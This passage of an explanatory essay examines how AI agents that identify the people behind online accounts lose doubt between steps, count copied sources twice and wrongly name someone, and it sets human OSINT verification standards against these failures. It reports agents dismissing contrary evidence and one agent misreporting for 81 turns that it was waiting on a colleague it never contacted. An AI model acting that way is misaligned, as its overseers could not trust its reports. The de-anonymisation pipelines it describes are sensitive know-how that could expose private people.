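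An agent can find contrary evidence and still explain it away. Wen and Li took 143 of their invented interviews with real people and replaced identifying details with plausible false ones. The models' average rate of correct identification fell from 75.1% to 34.2%. Several reasoning models detected that the altered details contradicted their candidate, but treated them as transcription noise and kept the name.

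In that experiment, the models that kept the right name were correct to dismiss the contradictions, because the researchers had planted them. But a real contradiction can look the same. The conflicting birth year is strong evidence against Velmarsh, but an agent could dismiss it as a slip of ebbtable's memory.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which an agent was clearly wrong to dismiss an objection. DeepSeek V4 Pro concluded from test data it had generated itself that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on a task. It considered whether the data might be harder than real data but rejected the idea for reasons that didn't address it, even though an earlier version of its test had produced 100% accuracy.

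Wen and Li also report a result that seems to contradict the claim that name searches lead agents to wrong identifications. Once a model had put the subject's true name in a query, over 99% of cases ended with the correct answer. For some models, the search mainly confirmed an identification they could already make. In 184 interviews, Kimi K3 searched for the right name no later than the round in which that name first appeared in the results, and in 166 of these the name was in its first query. When the researchers repeated the 184 cases without web search, Kimi K3 still named the right person in 81% of them.

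This is good evidence that agents seldom abandon the right name after searching for it. But the 99% covers only cases in which the agent searched for the true name, so it doesn't measure how often agents abandon a wrong one. An agent that kept every name it searched for, whatever the results, would score 100% on this measure while also keeping every wrong name. To find out whether searching corrects mistakes, researchers would have to count how many of the wrong names agents searched for were later dropped.

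### One source counted several times

A copied page can look like new evidence. Suppose the odds that Velmarsh is ebbtable start at 1 to 10,000. The agent then finds a sailing club page with tide readings that Velmarsh takes most mornings. If this page is 500 times more likely if she is ebbtable than if she isn't (a likelihood ratio of 500), the odds rise to 500 to 10,000, a probability of about 5%.

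The agent finds the same readings on a local news site and in a directory of clubs, both of which copied the club's page. These copies would exist whether or not Velmarsh runs the account, so they add no evidence and the probability should stay at 5%. If the agent treats the three pages as separate clues, it multiplies the odds by 500 three times and gets 12,500 to 1, or 99.99%. Counting just one of the copies would raise the probability to 96%.

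Exact copies are fairly easy to spot, but a rewritten article or an AI-generated summary may share no sentence with its source. Sources can also be partly independent. If two reporters separately interview the club's secretary and report the same claim, the second article is some evidence that the secretary made the claim, but no evidence that it is true.

The same error can make a wrong link in a dossier look confirmed. Suppose the manager's colleague posts on a local forum that ebbtable is Nora Velmarsh. Months later, someone else asks another agent who runs the account, and it finds the post. If the agent also assigns the post a likelihood ratio of 500, the probability that Velmarsh runs the account rises from 5% to 96%. But the post exists only because the first agent guessed Velmarsh. It would exist whether the guess was right or wrong, so its true ratio is 1. If a news site then reports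 the rumour and Velmarsh publicly denies it, the next agent will find three pages connecting her with the account.

Such loops, known as *circular sourcing*, existed long before AI agents. In 2008, a student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated the nickname, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of those newspapers as a source for the nickname.

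An agent's search can also lead back to the material it started from. The agent that Wen and Li ran on Anthropic's interviews often pointed to the published collection itself. That agent didn't mistake the collection for a person, but an agent that finds an old dossier will find a name in it. Dates can help reveal this circular sourcing. If every page connecting Velmarsh with ebbtable appeared after the first dossier, those pages may all derive from it.

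### When later steps correct the error

Agents recover from many of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help, often within a few steps. One agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake at the next step and later reopened the airline's site.

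The agent could see that it had typed in the wrong place, but an agent that makes a wrong link often gets no such signal. Searches for Velmarsh return plenty of pages, the agent reads them correctly, and the file grows as expected. Even with feedback, agents recovered from only 66 of 201 errors in one group of web tasks, which used a different model from the rest.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence that errors need not accumulate. The researchers passed answers along chains of two or three models, each of which could revise what the earlier ones had written. As individual claims passed from one model to the next, 54.6% of the transitions corrected or weakened an error and 7.3% made one worse. The models also removed or damaged some true claims, so factual accuracy in the three-model chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769 on a scale from 0 to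 1.

The models were answering questions on subjects such as photosynthesis, DNA and the Roman Empire. A later model can recognise a false statement about photosynthesis because it learned about the subject in training, but it didn't learn who runs ebbtable. If it sees only the file, it might notice two conflicting birth years if the file includes both, but it can't identify the real author from its training.

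An error can persist even after an agent notices a problem. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 31% of all the runs studied, but none of the responses removed the mistaken belief or decision. Because the researchers chose only failed runs, these figures overstate how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. An AI model also labelled the runs, reading each one only once.

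Wang and colleagues give an example of mistaken identity from a run in which an agent in a simulated company needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent gave its own chat account that name, sent the question to a different colleague, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex to reply. It never checked whom it had asked.

A model can find it harder to abandon a wrong idea after working on it. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten earlier search steps that had led nowhere. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of these runs, compared with 87% when the record was equally long but neutral and 100% when there was no record. Seven other models were also less likely to switch than with the neutral record, but by only 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

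Telling a model to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis can help, though not reliably. When Xiao and Yu did this, accuracy after a wrong suggestion from the user rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes a more structured approach. The agent compares several possible answers, checks each against every condition in the question and explains why it rejected the others. It can also request more searches instead of answering. This would make the conflicting birth year harder to overlook, but the agent could choose the deckhand only if its searches had found him.

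Correcting one mistake doesn't repair the work that depended on it. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested agents on business spreadsheets. MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 72% of the template tasks in which it had made one, but produced a fully correct spreadsheet in only 7%. But on financial models, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed an error in 50% of the affected tasks and got 45% completely right.

A dossier needs the same kind of repair. Suppose the agent notices the conflicting birth years and removes Velmarsh's name from ebbtable's profile, but leaves in "crews on a friend's sailing boat", which it learned from her club's page. The agent will then look for its next candidate among people who sail.

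## How doubt is lost between steps

When the agent first read ebbtable's posts, it wasn't sure that the author was an engineer. By the time the manager forwards the file, that doubt is gone, though nobody has found evidence to settle it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this *confidence laundering*. One step makes an uncertain decision and passes on only the result, in a tidy form that the next step relies on more than it should.

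Doubt can be lost when an agent chooses between three search queries. In one case, the agent gives the first query a 95% chance of being the best and the others 3% and 2%. In another, the chances are 36%, 34% and 30%. The search tool accepts only one query, so the agent submits the first one both times, and the next step receives no information about how close the choice was.

Shi and colleagues measure the loss as *entropy*, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the options:

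H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The clear win has an entropy of about 0.33 bits and the near-tie about 1.58, almost the maximum for three options. The submitted query has an entropy of zero in either case. A later step can still assess the query's risk, but if it receives only the query, its assessment must be the same for both.

Another of their examples is a question about where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If an agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, the next step has no sign that there were two composers to choose between.

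### From "may work on bridges" to "occupation confirmed"

Suppose the agent's first note about ebbtable is "may work on bridges". The agent puts the chance that the author is an engineer at 36%, a port official at 34% and a member of the repair crew at 30%.

| Step | What the agent records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the posts | "May work on bridges" | Nothing yet |
| Summarising the traits | "Engineer" | The word "may" and the other two occupations |
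| Filling in a database | Occupation: civil or structural engineer | That the entry is a guess |
| Checking Velmarsh's staff page | "Occupation confirmed" | That the page confirms her occupation, not the author's |

None of these steps looks like a mistake on its own. The summary keeps the most likely occupation, the database field has room for one value, and Velmarsh is an engineer. But the staff page contains no information about who wrote the posts, and because the agent had searched for engineers, almost any candidate it found would have passed this check.

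The discarded alternatives could have changed the search. Suppose the region has 1,000 civil and structural engineers, and the repair crew has 40 members. If the agent divides the 36% equally among the engineers, each has a 0.036% chance of being the author. Dividing the 30% equally among the crew gives each member a 0.75% chance, about 21 times as high. Engineer is the most likely occupation, but any one crew member is much more likely to be the author than any one engineer. An agent that receives only the database field can't make this comparison.

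### Whether one number can carry the doubt

Shi and colleagues argue that attaching a confidence score to each result is not enough, because a single number can show how much doubt there is but not what the doubt is about. They propose passing on part of the model's *hidden state*, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer.

To test this, they had Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, use web search to answer questions that require facts from several sources. They sampled 20 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They labelled a question uncertain if its answers were spread over many groups (high entropy). They then measured how well a second component could recover that label from what the first component passed on.

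| Passed on with the answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| A single uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| A description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the chance that the second component rates a randomly chosen uncertain question as riskier than a randomly chosen stable one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

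The hidden state clearly did best, but a single number may still be enough to convey the doubt. Each label was set by applying a cut-off to one number, the entropy of the 20 answers, so the second component could have recovered every label if the first had passed on that number. The experiment shows only that the particular score it used was a poor one.

The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. Of the 600 questions Shi and colleagues analysed, 77% to 82% counted as uncertain, depending on the difficulty level. If the proportion was similar in this comparison, a program that called every question uncertain would have been right about 79% of the time, as often as the one that received a description in words. The comparison also tested only whether the second component could detect uncertainty, not whether it made better decisions as a result.

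In their analysis, the model was uncertain about 78% of the questions labeled easy in the dataset and 77% of those labeled hard. A later step therefore can't recover the model's uncertainty from how difficult the task looks.

*LProp*, a follow-up by the same group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the information passed on helped to correct mistakes. Qwen3-8B first answered questions from private evidence. A second step then received information about that answer, along with new public evidence, and could change the answer. Adding up the results on four sets of questions gives these totals.

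| Passed to the second step | Correct answers out of 2,306 |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 1,548 (67.1%) |
| Probabilities of the possible answers | 1,625 (70.5%) |
| A short summary of the private evidence | 1,716 (74.4%) |
| Probabilities and hidden state | 1,751 (75.9%) |

The written summary gave over 80% of the improvement that the hidden state gave, while the probabilities alone gave less than 40%. This supports the group's argument that a bare number leaves out useful information. But the summary described the evidence, so it may have helped by passing on facts rather than doubt. The small difference between the summary and the hidden state is encouraging for dossiers, because an editor can read a summary.

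Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that even a single number can help a great deal if it is well calibrated. In their main set-up, one agent searches for the answer to part of a question and reports to a second agent, which searches further and answers the whole question. They trained the first agent to include in its report the probability that its answer was correct, and the second to use that probability.

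When the first agent passed on a probability with its answer, the pair answered 59.0% of questions correctly, averaged over three datasets. A pair trained without the probability answered 47.5% correctly, and a single trained agent answered 50.5%, so passing on an answer without any measure of confidence was worse than not dividing the work. When Fan and colleagues hid the probability from the trained second agent, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 50.0%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the agent had learned to rely on the probability. But the agent also searched more when the first agent's confidence was low, which is the appropriate response.

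The number mattered much less when the second agent reviewed a complete solution. Hiding it lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 76.3% on logic problems and from 78.7% to 77.4% on mathematics. The effect was probably small because the reviewer could check the solution's reasoning, whereas a database entry such as "engineer" contains no reasoning to check.

Passing on a badly calibrated probability can make a system less accurate than passing on none. In a variant where two agents each reported to a third, accuracy was 51.8% without the part of the training that directly calibrates the probability, compared with 54.8% for a system that passed on no confidence.

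Passing on uncertainty can also make the next step less overconfident. Shi and colleagues report this effect in every model they tested for it. Fan and colleagues measured it with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. Passing on a calibrated probability, along with the training to use it, reduced the score for final answers from 0.450 to 0.195.

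On questions that required four steps, the system without confidence scores got 17.2% of its answers right and had a Brier score of 0.674 (lower is better). It would have scored 0.828 if it had claimed complete certainty every time. The system with calibrated probabilities scored 0.174. It had largely learned to assign low probabilities, but still only 20.2% of its answers were right.

These results support passing on a number together with the main alternatives and the reasons for doubt. A score of 36% would be a reason not to rely on "engineer" in the next step, but considering the repair crew would require the list of alternatives. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, argues that a score given only at the final step comes too late for diagnosis. If the agent calls the match with Velmarsh "40% likely" at the end, the manager still doesn't know that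 the weak point was her occupation.

### A verifier that sees only one candidate

Whether a second model can restore lost doubt by checking the result depends on what information it receives. In the LinkedIn pipeline of Lermen and colleagues, a cheaper model first chooses a candidate. To keep costs down, the model that gives the confidence score receives only that candidate.

They used a similar arrangement to match Reddit users by their opinions about films. There, the first model also gave a confidence score, but the system used it only to choose which candidate to pass to the second model. The final score therefore came from a model that was not given the other candidates.

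Lermen and colleagues illustrate the process with invented reviews of an invented film. The target praises an actor in a rooftop fight. Candidate A likes the visuals, B praises the actor and the rooftop scene, and C thinks the actor was miscast. The first model chooses B with a confidence of 0.85. The second compares longer passages by the target and B, finds that both also mention neon lighting, and raises the confidence to 0.94. Its stated reason is that three such details are unlikely to occur together by chance.

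Some of that increase may be justified, since the second model read more text. But it didn't read A's longer posts, which might also include praise for the neon lighting on the roof. The three details also aren't independent, because someone describing the scene could easily mention the actor and the lighting together.

The verifier can judge what the Fellegi–Sunter method calls *m*, the probability of these similarities if the two accounts belong to the same person. It also needs *u*, the probability of the same similarities if the accounts belong to different people. The other candidates are some of the best evidence about *u*, but the verifier doesn't receive them. It can judge how closely B resembles the target, but not whether the runner-up resembles the target just as closely.

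Suppose a later search finds one of Velmarsh's colleagues, who also lives in Saltmere and sails. A verifier that examines the two women separately might give Velmarsh a score of 0.9 and her colleague 0.8. If only one person wrote the posts, these scores can't both be probabilities of authorship, because they add up to more than 1.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes a way to correct such scores. A model generates rival claims and states its confidence in each. If the total confidence across all the claims, including the original, is more than 1, the method divides the confidence in the original claim by that total. In a simple version with just these two women, Velmarsh's score becomes 0.9/1.7, or 53%, and her colleague's becomes 47%, which shows that they are nearly tied. But neither woman is the author, and the method can't assign the deckhand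 any probability if he isn't among the rivals.

A verifier that sees only one candidate can still be useful. In the film test, Lermen and colleagues found that the verifier's score was a substantially better measure of confidence than the gap between the two highest similarity scores. This is good evidence that reading one pair carefully can beat a crude comparison of many. But it doesn't show that ignoring the runner-up is harmless, because no capable model read the runner-up's posts in full. A fairer test would give the same verifier the top two candidates and check whether it made fewer mistakes.

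They also had a model compare proposed matches for different accounts and rank them by plausibility. On Reddit histories split by date, this raised the share of users found at 90% precision from 47.8% to 67.3%. On the film data, it found only 3.6%, compared with 8.7% using the verifier's scores, although the ranking model was weaker. This method doesn't compare rival candidates for the same account either. It might rank the link between ebbtable and Velmarsh above a link between two other people without considering her colleague.

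### What "confidence" can mean

In a file, the word *confidence* may mean a score that ranks candidates, a label that a model chose, or the probability that the named person is the right one. The manager is asking for the probability.

A *ranking score* puts candidates in order. Lermen and colleagues found that their similarity score ranked the right account first for about 60% of Reddit users whose matching account was in the pool. They then sorted 10,000 users, half of whom had no match, by each user's highest score. Users with a match were hardly more likely to be near the top than in a random order. A score can therefore be good for choosing between candidates for one account and nearly useless for deciding whether any of them is right.

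A *verbal label*, such as "high", is the model's own description of its answer. These labels can be informative, but their meaning varies between models. In Wen and Li's invented interviews with real people, 44% of the names that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview marked "High" were correct, compared with 97% of those it marked "Very High". For six of the stronger configurations, the gap was only 7 to 22 percentage points. An operator who accepted "High" answers from one of those configurations could make far more mistakes by doing the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

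A confidence label's meaning can also change with the tools a model has. With web search, 99% of the names that DeepSeek-V4 Flash marked "Very High" were right, compared with 55% without search. It gave far fewer names without search, 440 rather than 2,087, but it marked 60.5% of them "High" or "Very High", compared with 14.9% with search. It therefore gave nearly as many confident names without search (about 266) as with it (about 311).

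Other models became more cautious without search. The share of names that Kimi K3 marked "High" or "Very High" fell from 21.1% to 6.5%, and for GLM-5.3 Flash it fell from 11.7% to 2.5%. More than 93% of the names they still marked this way were right. GLM-5.3 Flash named the right person in at least 15% of the interviews without search, but its confident answers covered only 5.6%. Wen and Li interpret this as the model assigning too few high-confidence labels. An operator who accepted only names with those labels would discard many correct ones.

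More reasoning sometimes helped. With more reasoning, the share of GPT-5 Mini's high-confidence names that were right rose from 44.2% to 69.2%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, that share stayed at about 94%, but the model gave confident answers for 36.0% of interviews, up from 29.3%. Operators therefore need to recheck the confidence labels whenever they change the model, its reasoning setting or its access to search.

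Even a well-tested confidence label doesn't give the probability that the agent has named the right person in a new case. Everyone in Wen and Li's test had a public identity to find. In a group where fewer people had one, a smaller share of the names marked "high confidence" would be right, even if the agent's error rates stayed the same.

Numerical scores can mislead in the same way. A verifier's score of 0.94 can safely be read as a 94% probability only if the verifier is well calibrated on comparable accounts. Intelligence analysts give their verbal grades fixed meanings, but asking a model to use the same words doesn't ensure that its answers fit those meanings.

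### Qualifications lost in summaries

Doubt that is still in the final file can disappear when someone shortens the file. Most of the evidence on this comes from scientific writing, where authors use words such as "may" and "suggests" to limit their claims. *SciZoom* (2026) compared the abstracts of machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into wide use. The later abstracts used such words 22.8% less often (1.45 per 1,000 words, down from 1.88). AI-assisted editing could explain the drop, but scientists may also have changed how they write for other reasons.

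*LLM or Human?* (2026) cites more direct evidence from Peters and Chin-Yee, who compared models' summaries with the original papers and with experts' summaries and found that the models tended to exaggerate claims and overgeneralise. *Generics in science communication* (2026) examines one form of overgeneralisation, broad statements that leave out qualifiers such as "some" or "in this sample". It warns that models may give such statements too much weight and summarise findings more broadly than the original scientists would accept.

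Doubt can be lost before a model writes anything, if the model reads only a summary. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a model judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model usually judged the result to be stated more strongly in the abstract than in the discussion section, where authors tend to put more of their caveats. The study used one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. But an agent that reads only the summary of an earlier dossier has the same problem, because it can't restore a caveat that the summary left out.

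Summaries sometimes add too much doubt. *LLM or Human?* also describes work on medical evidence in which models overstated some results but made others more ambiguous than the evidence warranted. Adding "possibly" to every sentence of the Velmarsh file would not fix it, because that would hide the difference between her employer, which is documented, and her connection with ebbtable, which is a guess.

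Readers can't rely on the prose to reveal such problems, because natural-sounding text can pass as genuine. Wen and Li's readers knew that some of the interviews were invented but couldn't tell which. They were judging whether a human had spoken, not whether the statements were accurate, so the test doesn't measure how far people would trust a dossier.

Citations can add to the false reassurance. A manager who follows the link beside "occupation confirmed" to Velmarsh's staff page may become more confident that she is ebbtable. "Probably Nora Velmarsh, occupation confirmed" then becomes "it's Nora Velmarsh, the engineer" in the email to the colleague.

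## How human investigators check an identification

The email about Nora Velmarsh is worded like a finding, so its reader has to work out whether anyone has checked it. Open-source investigators have methods for checking identifications, though *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) notes that most of their handbooks teach tools and that written standards of method are recent.

The best known of these standards is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) published with the University of California, Berkeley. It is for people who research alleged war crimes and human rights violations online and whose evidence may have to stand up in court. An online summary, *Berkeley Protocol* (2025), lists its six phases as online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and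 analysis.

### Checks before anyone uses a name

Investigators save the evidence before they judge it, because posts disappear and pages change. OHCHR tells them to record the web address, the page's source code, an image of the whole page and the time of capture. They also compute a *hash*, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the saved file. If ebbtable deleted the post about leaving school, an investigator without a saved copy could no longer show that the author's birth year conflicts with Velmarsh's.

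The Protocol divides verification into three parts: the source (who posted the item, how they could know and what they might want), the file (its hidden data and any signs of editing) and the content (whether it fits other evidence about the place and time). An Amnesty International checklist, published by Advocacy Assembly, covers most of the same points, with questions such as whether the content is original, who uploaded it and what else corroborates it.

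Both documents mainly help investigators decide whether a video or post shows what it appears to show. The uploader's identity is one of several questions they cover, but it is the only question in the ebbtable case.

Tracing each claim to its source helps investigators check an identification. The agent's note "occupation confirmed" is based on Velmarsh's staff page, but its claim that the account's author is an engineer is only a guess. The investigator then looks for facts that would rule Velmarsh out, such as her being abroad on a morning when the account, ebbtable, described the harbour. A second reviewer should get the posts and several candidates without learning which one the investigator prefers.

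The last check is to contact Velmarsh, the person identified. A denial is weak evidence, since the true author would probably deny it too. But she may know of facts that no search would find, such as a week in hospital, which the investigator can then confirm. Contact also tells her that someone suspects her, and could lead a guilty person to delete evidence. It therefore makes sense to contact her after the other checks, but before anyone publishes or acts on the name.

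### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have a shorthand for the quality of a report. The *Admiralty code*, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a version with these meanings:

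| Grade for the source | Grade for the information |
|---|---|
| A: wholly reliable | 1: wholly credible |
| B: reliable most of the time | 2: likely to be true |
| C: reasonably reliable | 3: could be true |
| D: often unreliable | 4: in doubt |
| E: not reliable | 5: unlikely to be true |
| F: nobody can judge the source | 6: nobody can judge the information |

Because the source and the claim are graded separately, an analyst can record that a trusted source has said something improbable (A5). An analyst might give A1 to the engineering firm's staff page for the claim that Velmarsh works there. The forum post naming her as ebbtable would get F6, meaning that neither its source nor its truth can be judged, if its writer is unknown and nothing else bears on the claim. A file can therefore contain many A1 facts about a person even when the claim linking that person to the account is graded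 F6. An older NATO standard reserved the top credibility grade for information that a separate source had confirmed, so two copies of the sailing club's page would not have raised its grade.

People find it hard to assign the two grades independently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review earlier evidence that graders mostly choose matching pairs such as B2 or C3. They also cite a study in which analysts who rated the same report twice were less consistent when its two grades conflicted.

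Converting grades into probabilities can mislead too. Karvetski and Mandel cite unpublished results from 82 intelligence experts, who on average gave an A1 claim a 93% chance of being accurate, a C3 claim 61% and an F3 claim 53%. Those figures may be reasonable for a claim with two plausible answers. But if an unknown forum user picks one resident of the Saltmere region out of a million, 53% is far too high without other evidence.

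### Fixed words for probability

US intelligence analysts must also use standard terms for how likely something is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), sets seven bands of likelihood.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
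| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The three matching traits gave Velmarsh a 42% probability of being ebbtable, which should be described as "unlikely", even though she was the best candidate the agent had found. The conflicting birth year lowered the probability to about 4%, or "almost no chance".

In the directive, *confidence* means how good the basis for a judgment is, as distinct from likelihood, and analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also separate evidence from assumptions, explain what follows if a crucial assumption is wrong, and assess plausible alternatives. Under these rules, a report on ebbtable would have to state that the search for Velmarsh was based on the assumption that the author is an engineer.

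Standard terms help only if readers know what they mean. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements that used the directive's terms. Readers' interpretations matched the official numerical ranges 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% when the numbers followed in brackets. Putting the numbers behind a link or in a pop-up note did not help much. A report should give the range beside the term each time.

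That experiment tested only whether readers understand a judgment. There is much less evidence about whether the judgment is good. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, which describes itself as the first empirical study of the directive's criteria, calls their effectiveness "a potentially perilous assumption" unless it is explicitly tested.

### Comparing rival candidates

*Analysis of competing hypotheses*, devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, is a well-known technique for weighing the alternatives that the directive demands. An analyst lists every plausible explanation and every relevant piece of evidence in a table, then marks how well each piece fits each explanation. The analyst discards evidence that fits every explanation equally well, since it can't help to choose between them, then counts only the marks for poor fit and favors the explanation with the fewest. Finally, the analyst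 tests how much the result depends on a few pieces of evidence and notes what future evidence would change it.

Suppose an investigator asks at the harbour who else could have known about the bearing, and learns of the deckhand on the works barge.

| Candidate | Lives near Saltmere | Could explain the late bearing | Has reason to watch the tide | Left school the year the ferry stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
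| Nora Velmarsh | Fits | Fits: works for the repair firm | Fits: sails | Doesn't fit |
| The deckhand | Fits | Fits: heard the site engineer | Fits: works on a barge | Fits |
| Someone not yet found | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The first three observations made Velmarsh look like a strong match, but they don't distinguish her from the deckhand. Only the school year does, and it favours the deckhand by a factor of at least 19, based on the earlier figures.

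The investigator should test this one remark, because so much now depends on it. Ebbtable may have misremembered the year, or Velmarsh's profile may be misleading about her age. The investigator can then check the dated posts. If ebbtable described the water at the harbour wall on the morning Velmarsh was speaking at a conference in another city, that would also count against her being ebbtable, unless the reading came from an online tide gauge. The deckhand could still be the better of two wrong candidates, as in the last row.

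### Whether the technique improves judgment

Experiments don't support the claim in the training text *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that the method is a "surprisingly effective, proven process". In one experiment, researchers gave 50 British intelligence analysts an invented case in which a detained man belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. Half of the analysts had just learned the method and had to use it.

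The four probabilities should have added up to 100%. Their total averaged 177% among analysts who used the technique and 154% among the others. The average error, measured against the answers from Bayes' theorem, was 26 percentage points with the technique and 21 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that the technique does harm, but it gives no sign that the technique improves accuracy.

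Karvetski and Mandel then tested the technique on less clear-cut evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists, based on a background check and two informants with Admiralty grades. The cases had no correct answers, so they measured whether each participant's judgments were consistent with one another and with that participant's own reading of the evidence. The technique gave no advantage on any of the measures, and people who used it also gave weight to evidence that favoured neither explanation. The participants weren't professional analysts, but together with the first experiment, the results make the claim of a "proven" method hard to defend.

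The scoring is part of the problem. It throws away information by ignoring evidence in favour of an explanation, and it leaves out how probable each explanation was to begin with. Dhami et al. (2019), who analysed the experiment on British analysts, warn that the technique departs from Bayes' theorem when these starting probabilities are very unequal. They are unequal in Saltmere, where any one member of the small repair crew was about 21 times as likely to be the author as any one engineer. The technique also gives no guidance on evidence that isn't independent, and Karvetski and Mandel report an earlier finding that its users treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence.

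The technique did help the British analysts who used it recognise which traits were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the traits' actual usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. But this did not lead to better probability estimates, which is a reason to use a rival-candidate table to find the observation that matters and then calculate the probabilities separately.

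Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% helped more than the technique did, reducing the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people. This supports using a second reviewer, as long as the reviewers make their estimates separately.

### The false naming after the Boston Marathon bombing

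In April 2013, internet users accused a missing student of the Boston Marathon bombing. He had no connection to it. After two bombs exploded near the finish line on 15 April, users of the forum site Reddit began searching photographs of the crowd for suspects. On 18 April, the FBI released images of two unnamed men and asked the public for help.

The student had disappeared from Providence, Rhode Island, a month earlier, and his family had spread his picture online to help find him. A former schoolmate wrote on Twitter that the student looked like one of the men, and Reddit users began comparing the pictures. In the early hours of 19 April, a Twitter user claimed that police had named the student over their radio. Thousands of people, including journalists, repeated the claim. By morning, news organisations had the names of the real suspects, two brothers. The FBI had identified one of them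 from his fingerprints.

The journalist Alexis Madrigal later went through police radio recordings and found no mention of the student. Officers had spelled out another man's surname that night, and the online claim gave that name to the other suspect. Reddit apologised to the student's family. The authorities recovered his body from a river in Providence the following week, and he had probably died before the bombing.

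Tracing the claim to its origin would have stopped it from spreading. The message cited the police radio, but hardly anyone who passed it on had listened to the recordings. Each repetition looked like confirmation, and when journalists repeated the claim, an editor seemed to have approved it. A claim from an unknown source about an unheard broadcast rated F6 under the Admiralty code, but readers treated it as if it came from the police.

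The resemblance was weak evidence because the FBI's images were grainy and a great many young men would have looked similar. People compared the student with the images because his family's appeal had made his photographs easy to find, much as Velmarsh's conference talk put her in the agent's pool of candidates. His disappearance seemed to fit the theory, but it also meant that nobody could say where he had been on the day of the bombing, so there was no evidence about his movements either way.

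Reporters telephoned the family repeatedly during the night, but his name had already spread, so the calls came too late to work as a check. The family could not have supplied an alibi, but if a reporter had called before publication, they could have said that no investigator had named him to them. The fingerprint match, by contrast, distinguished between the candidates.

### What current agents check

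*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies to find out how much of this work automated systems do. Of the 37 core studies, 14 dealt mainly with collecting information, 12 with analysing it, 6 with verification and 4 with human review.

Some systems check their own output. One compares new findings with a stored graph of earlier ones before reporting them, but its designers published no figures on how well this works. Another method looks up evidence for each step of a model's reasoning and revises steps that fail this check. It raised accuracy by 4.5% and 5.9% on two sets of general-knowledge questions, not on investigations. A third system cites retrieved documents for its statements, and 96% of its citations were accurate.

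Palmieri and colleagues also found no system that keeps snapshots of its sources, and none that records where its claims came from well enough for a court. Several papers propose that a person should approve an agent's work at set points, but none tested whether reviewers would catch the agent's mistakes. Reviewers may miss them, since in one small experiment ten professional threat hunters judged machine-written fake reports to be true about as often as real ones. The stages of work that the survey counts don't include contacting the subject.

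Language models are also weak at comparing rival suspects. When researchers tested them on the work of real cyber-threat analysts, the models sorted incoming articles adequately, but none wrote an acceptable report on complex cases, which involve telling apart attackers who use overlapping methods. Yet in another test, GPT-4o beat human experts on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, 91% to 72%. A high score on such questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can decide between two suspects.

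The survey's main criticism is of how the systems were evaluated. More than twenty of the studies name *hallucination*, meaning invented or unsupported statements, as a problem, but only one measured its rate in an actual OSINT system, the one with accurate citations. The rate was 4% on a private and carefully selected collection of documents, and the system failed to complete 11% of its tasks. Eliminating hallucination would not protect Velmarsh, whose file is accurate apart from the link. Developers tested their agents only on genuine material, although another study found that about 9% of 1.96 million tweets from OSINT communities were misinformation.

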